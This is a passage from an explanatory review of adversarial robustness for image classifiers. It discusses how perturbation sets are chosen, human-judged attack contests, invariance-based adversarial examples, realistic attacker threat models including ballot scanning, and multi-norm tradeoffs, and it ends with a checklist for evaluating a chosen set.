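The table also shows that a designer can gain some protection against a set of attacks without defining that set, which counts against a strict reading of "required". Training on one ℓ2 ball more than tripled the mean score on attacks outside it. Kang and colleagues could measure this partial protection only because they had defined all six test attacks and their sizes, and their benchmark proves nothing about other attacks.

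### Adapting to new attacks as they appear

Designers who cannot foresee every attack can retrain when a new one appears. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the field with accompanying test software, summarises two studies by Dai and colleagues. One, from 2023, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for the model, accuracy was below random guessing, even for models whose average accuracy across the attacks had improved. Accuracy can fall below chance because an attacker can push a weak classifier's accuracy to zero.

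The second study, from 2025, proposed continual robust training. The designer trains the network further as new attacks appear, adding a penalty based on the network's output scores to try to preserve its robustness to earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues tried more than 100 combinations of attacks. Talluri reports that the method kept more of the earlier robustness, but objects that all the "new" attacks came from a fixed list and that the method offers no guarantee against attacks outside it.

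This is close to Montasser and colleagues' learner facing a live attacker, but their learner can update on one altered image and its true label. Adversarial training needs a program that can make a similar alteration to every training image, at a chosen strength. If a company catches a single picture that fooled its classifier, someone first has to work out what the attacker did and how much the same method could change an image. The designer can therefore start without a set of possible alterations for future attacks, but has to define one for each attack before training against it in this way.

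### Letting people decide what counts

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no formula for the allowed images. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would see all its code and weights and could submit any picture, whether or not they had made it from an existing photograph. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture was unambiguously a bird, or unambiguously a bicycle, and the classifier confidently gave the other label.

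The main rules were these:

- A classifier could abstain on at most 20% of a private collection of clean pictures and had to label the rest correctly. It could abstain on any attacked picture.
- One confident mistake would break a defence.
- Each team could submit at most ten attacks a day. The organisers would publish the attacks weekly, and defenders could appeal against the judges' decision.
- The first selected defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

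The usual test keeps the true class certain by allowing only changes within a small radius. The human judges could replace the set because they would label each submitted picture directly, so its distance from any original would not matter.

A panel of judges meets the other requirements for a usable set less well. Checking each picture takes several people, so the organisers had to limit the number of attacks. The rule also provides no region that a training program could search or a verifier could bound.

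Brown and colleagues themselves proposed a warm-up stage that would test defences against three attacks defined in advance: two that alter pixels without using gradients, and the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues. The organisers expected some entries to be tailored to these attacks and to fail against others, but still wanted researchers to beat all three conclusively before the open contest began. The paper is a proposal and reports neither a completed warm-up nor a winner, so it provides no evidence that any defence can meet the contest's standard.

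In the contest, one misclassified picture whose label all the judges agree on is enough to refute a robustness claim, without a formula. The contest gives much less information about a defence that survives. Ninety days without a successful attack might mean that the classifier is robust, that it abstains on nearly everything unusual, or that few skilled people tried to break it. The contest also records only whether a defence was broken, so it gives no percentage for comparing two defences that both fail.

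## Checking that the set matches the real threat

A program can check whether an image belongs to a perturbation set, but not whether the set describes the threat well. The set may be so large that it contains images whose true class has changed, or so small that it leaves out changes real attackers would make. In either case, a proof or a robust accuracy figure can be correct for the set but misleading about the real threat.

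### Images in the set whose class has changed

An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues searched the ball for images whose true class has changed although the classifier's answer has not. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples. In one of them, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

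Their search program doesn't use a classifier. For each MNIST test digit, it takes training digits of other classes, rotates and shifts them slightly, and picks the one closest to the test digit. It then changes the test digit towards that training digit, within the permitted limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an altered digit as having changed class if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

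| Images | Share whose class changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, altered by the program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, altered by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, altered by the program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, altered by hand | 88% |

They also tested a provably robust network on the altered digits. For 87% of MNIST test images, a certificate guarantees that this network gives the original label everywhere within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that radius, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

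The proof contains no mathematical error, but where people see a different digit, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack if the true class stays constant in the ball around every clean image. They consider this a mild assumption, partly because images of different classes usually lie far apart. But even when the images in a dataset are far apart, the ball around one of them can contain an image of a different class that is not in the dataset, such as one of the altered digits.

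### Why more robustness can mean more error

Each image has a smallest change that gives it a different true class. Suppose a change of 0.35 turns a particular 3 into a 5. A classifier that is robust at radius 0.3 can still label the 5 correctly, but one that is robust at radius 0.4 must call it a 3. Raising certified accuracy at 0.4 therefore adds errors on images like this 5.

Tramèr and colleagues saw this effect in networks they trained with PGD. The larger the training radius, the less often the networks' labels matched people's labels for digits whose class had changed. At radius 0.3, a program's alterations changed the class of 21 digits. An ordinary network matched people's labels on 33% of these, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 matched none. Another defence, Binary-ABS, had an empirical robust accuracy of 60% at radius 0.4 but matched people's labels on only 8% of the digits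 that changed class at that radius.

These samples are small and contain only images chosen because their class had changed, so they don't show that an ordinary network is better overall. An ordinary network is still far easier to fool with ordinary attacks. But even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the class-changing digits, so a small training radius may not avoid the problem entirely.

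Clean test images don't reveal these errors because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8 and is barely affected by ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. People don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. When the researchers added small rotations and shifts to the training attack, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

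Photographs have the same problem at large enough radii. In their human test, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images became invalid under attack at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and note that some defences are trained for even larger changes, of 32/255. On ImageNet, they show an ℓ2 change of length 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, although random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

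A better distance would help, but a perfect one is unrealistic to expect. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every image by its nearest labelled neighbour. The alternative sets described earlier can reduce the problem, but their designers still have to test them on people.

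Such tests can prove that a set is too large but not that it is small enough. At radius 0.4, the program changed the class of 37% of its digits, while a person with an image editor did so for 88%. An evaluator who relied on the program alone would have missed most of the digits whose class could be changed.

### What real attackers may do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real situations that fit the usual threat model. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have.

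| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that no one can tell from the original | No compelling example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | Getting past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Any input with the required content | Sending an advertisement past a spam filter |
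| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A small norm ball best fits the situation in the top row. In the other situations, it leaves out most of what the attacker can do. Someone uploading a pirated boxing match can crop the video or add a wide border, because viewers will tolerate it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Subtlety may help some attackers, but they can usually use a cruder method instead.

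The usual threat model also gives the attacker a random clean image to alter. A spammer can instead design a picture from scratch. An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it, because any clean image that the classifier gets wrong will do. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Bartoldson's robust network misclassifies 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would need to try about 16 on average. With the best ordinary network, which misclassifies 0.5%, the attacker would need to try about 200.

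Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which increases error on clean inputs should count as less secure unless its designers can say what limits the attacker. In a separate passage, Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees, arguing that it matters how easily attackers can find and repeat an error, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defence is worth using only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs.

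The same calculation works for Bartoldson's network. It gets 5.8 percentage points fewer clean images right than the best ordinary network, but it gets 73.7% of attacked images right, while the ordinary network would get almost none. The two networks are equally good when attacks make up about 7% of inputs, assuming that every error is equally bad and that attackers stay within 8/255.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only background pixels away from the digit. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Any norm ball large enough to contain these images would also contain images of other digits, so enlarging the usual ball would make the set too broad instead of too narrow. Drawing a single straight line across the digit also fooled the network, in a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

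### Ballots, where small changes matter

A threat model of small perturbations fits paper ballots better. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that the classifier reads the bubble as filled. Voters see the ballot before they mark it, so the noise must not look like a mark. White-box access is also realistic, because US voting standards forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary.

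The choice of norm depends on the physical process. In one study, researchers printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images made with six attacks on four classifiers. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks worked best on the digital images, but after printing and scanning, ℓ1 or ℓ2 worked best, depending on the classifier. A defender who tested only digital images could have prepared for the wrong norm.

Their model of an election also shows how much robust accuracy the defender needs. Suppose that candidate B would win by 50% to 48%, with 2% of ballots left blank, and that the attacker wants A to win. When the classifier wrongly detects a mark for A, a vote for B becomes an invalid ballot with two marks, and a blank ballot becomes a vote for A. Each affected ballot reduces B's lead by 0.52 votes on average, so the lead disappears once the attack affects about 3.8% of all ballots. If the attacker controlled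 all the printing, 95% robust accuracy on empty bubbles would not protect this result.

### Protection against one norm can cost protection against another

Adding more kinds of change to a set that is too small makes the classifier's task harder. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain one reason with an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, noisy numbers that are slightly correlated with the class.

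Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features. Each averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages +300 or −300, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature enough to reverse the sign of their sum, but can change the strong feature by only 0.06. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum by only 2. A classifier can therefore resist the ℓ∞ attack by using the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attack by using the sum.

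A classifier for this task cannot resist both the ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ1 attack. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. After the ℓ1 attack, an input of class −1 has the same pattern. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" cautions that real data are more complicated than its simple theoretical model, and it reports a milder conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness on CIFAR-10. The radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1. A network trained for ℓ∞ kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more effective norm for each image. Training on the more harmful attack for each image raised this to 61.1%. Without any conflict,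 it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a separate ℓ1-trained network under ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1 results may be too high, because they rely partly on SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack that Croce and Hein later improved on.

On MNIST, networks trained separately against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks resisted them well, but a single network trained against all three had only about 50% robust accuracy. This was partly because gradient masking made the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training look less harmful than they were.

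An attacker may also combine changes, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted ℓ∞ noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained against both kinds of change. The network kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. A threat model that only allows each kind of change separately can therefore still be too small.

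*S2O* (2026), which presents a method of training for several norms, reports results for two combinations of radii. The first is 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the ℓ2 ball already contains the whole ℓ∞ ball. Including ℓ∞ makes this test look broader without making it harder. In the second combination, with radii of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, no ball contains another.

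Talluri compared the ℓ∞ scores of ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard with their accuracy under several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 percentage points below their ℓ∞ score, and their accuracy under the worst norm, usually ℓ1, was 23.5 points below it. The gap between the average and the worst norm is therefore 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 23.5.

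The true loss is probably larger, because Talluri used only one ℓ1 attack, with radii from 1 to 10. A drop of 23.5 points would leave a leading network that scored about 71% under ℓ∞ with about 47%, but Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained network kept only 16.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 8.

### Images far from any photograph

A norm ball also leaves out pictures that do not start from a photograph in the collection. Reznik and colleagues tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on such pictures. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two networks confidently placed in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". This produced 1,008 controversial images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

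Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it and another network give different answers. The majority choice among the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks disagreed on every image, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average 50%. But one network could still have scored far above the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four scored near that range with real participants.

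The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest link.

None of this refutes the networks' robust accuracy, because their threat model covers only images within 4/255 of a photograph and the generated images did not have to meet that limit. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show that adversarial training made agreement worse. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network when it and an ordinary one disagreed.

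*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies another failure far outside the usual ball, in which an attacker changes a picture greatly but the classifier keeps its original answer. A test that checks only for changed answers within a small radius would miss it.

### The case for norm balls

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm balls do not match real threats well, but still consider them useful. They think a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. An attacker who can make large changes can usually also make small ones. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

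This argument is weaker when the attacker cannot set exact pixel values. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not control the camera, the light or the angle, so a digital attack may succeed even when no physical attack would. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that norm balls allow attackers too much in this respect and too little in others.

Some researchers defend the norm ball as a minimum requirement for systems where security matters. They doubt that anyone can formally define when two pictures have similar meanings. Methods developed for the norm ball also carry over to other sets, such as rotations.

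They argue that a proof of robustness ends the contest between attackers and defenders within the stated set. They think certification works best when training prepares the network for the proof, and they concede that certified defences were not widely used in 2023. Cullen and colleagues stressed that a certificate does not show that the network's answer is right.

The case for using norm balls as a test is convincing when the radius is small enough to preserve the true class. The case for using them as a training goal is weaker, because training a classifier to pass the test lowers its accuracy on clean images, and the MNIST results suggest that it can also make the classifier insensitive to changes that matter.

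### A checklist for a chosen set

1. **Name the attacker and what they gain.** If a cruder attack would achieve the same thing, robustness on the chosen set will not stop them.
2. **Check what the attacker controls.** Find out whether they can choose the starting picture and set exact pixel values. If they have to print or photograph the image, test it after that step.
3. **Show people images from the edge of the set.** Include some that a person has altered by hand to change the class. If people often see a new class, reduce the radius or change the set.
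4. **Attack from outside the set.** Try a larger radius, other norms, rotations and mixtures, and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them.
5. **Work out the cost.** Compare clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network, and estimate what share of inputs would have to be attacks for the defence to pay off.
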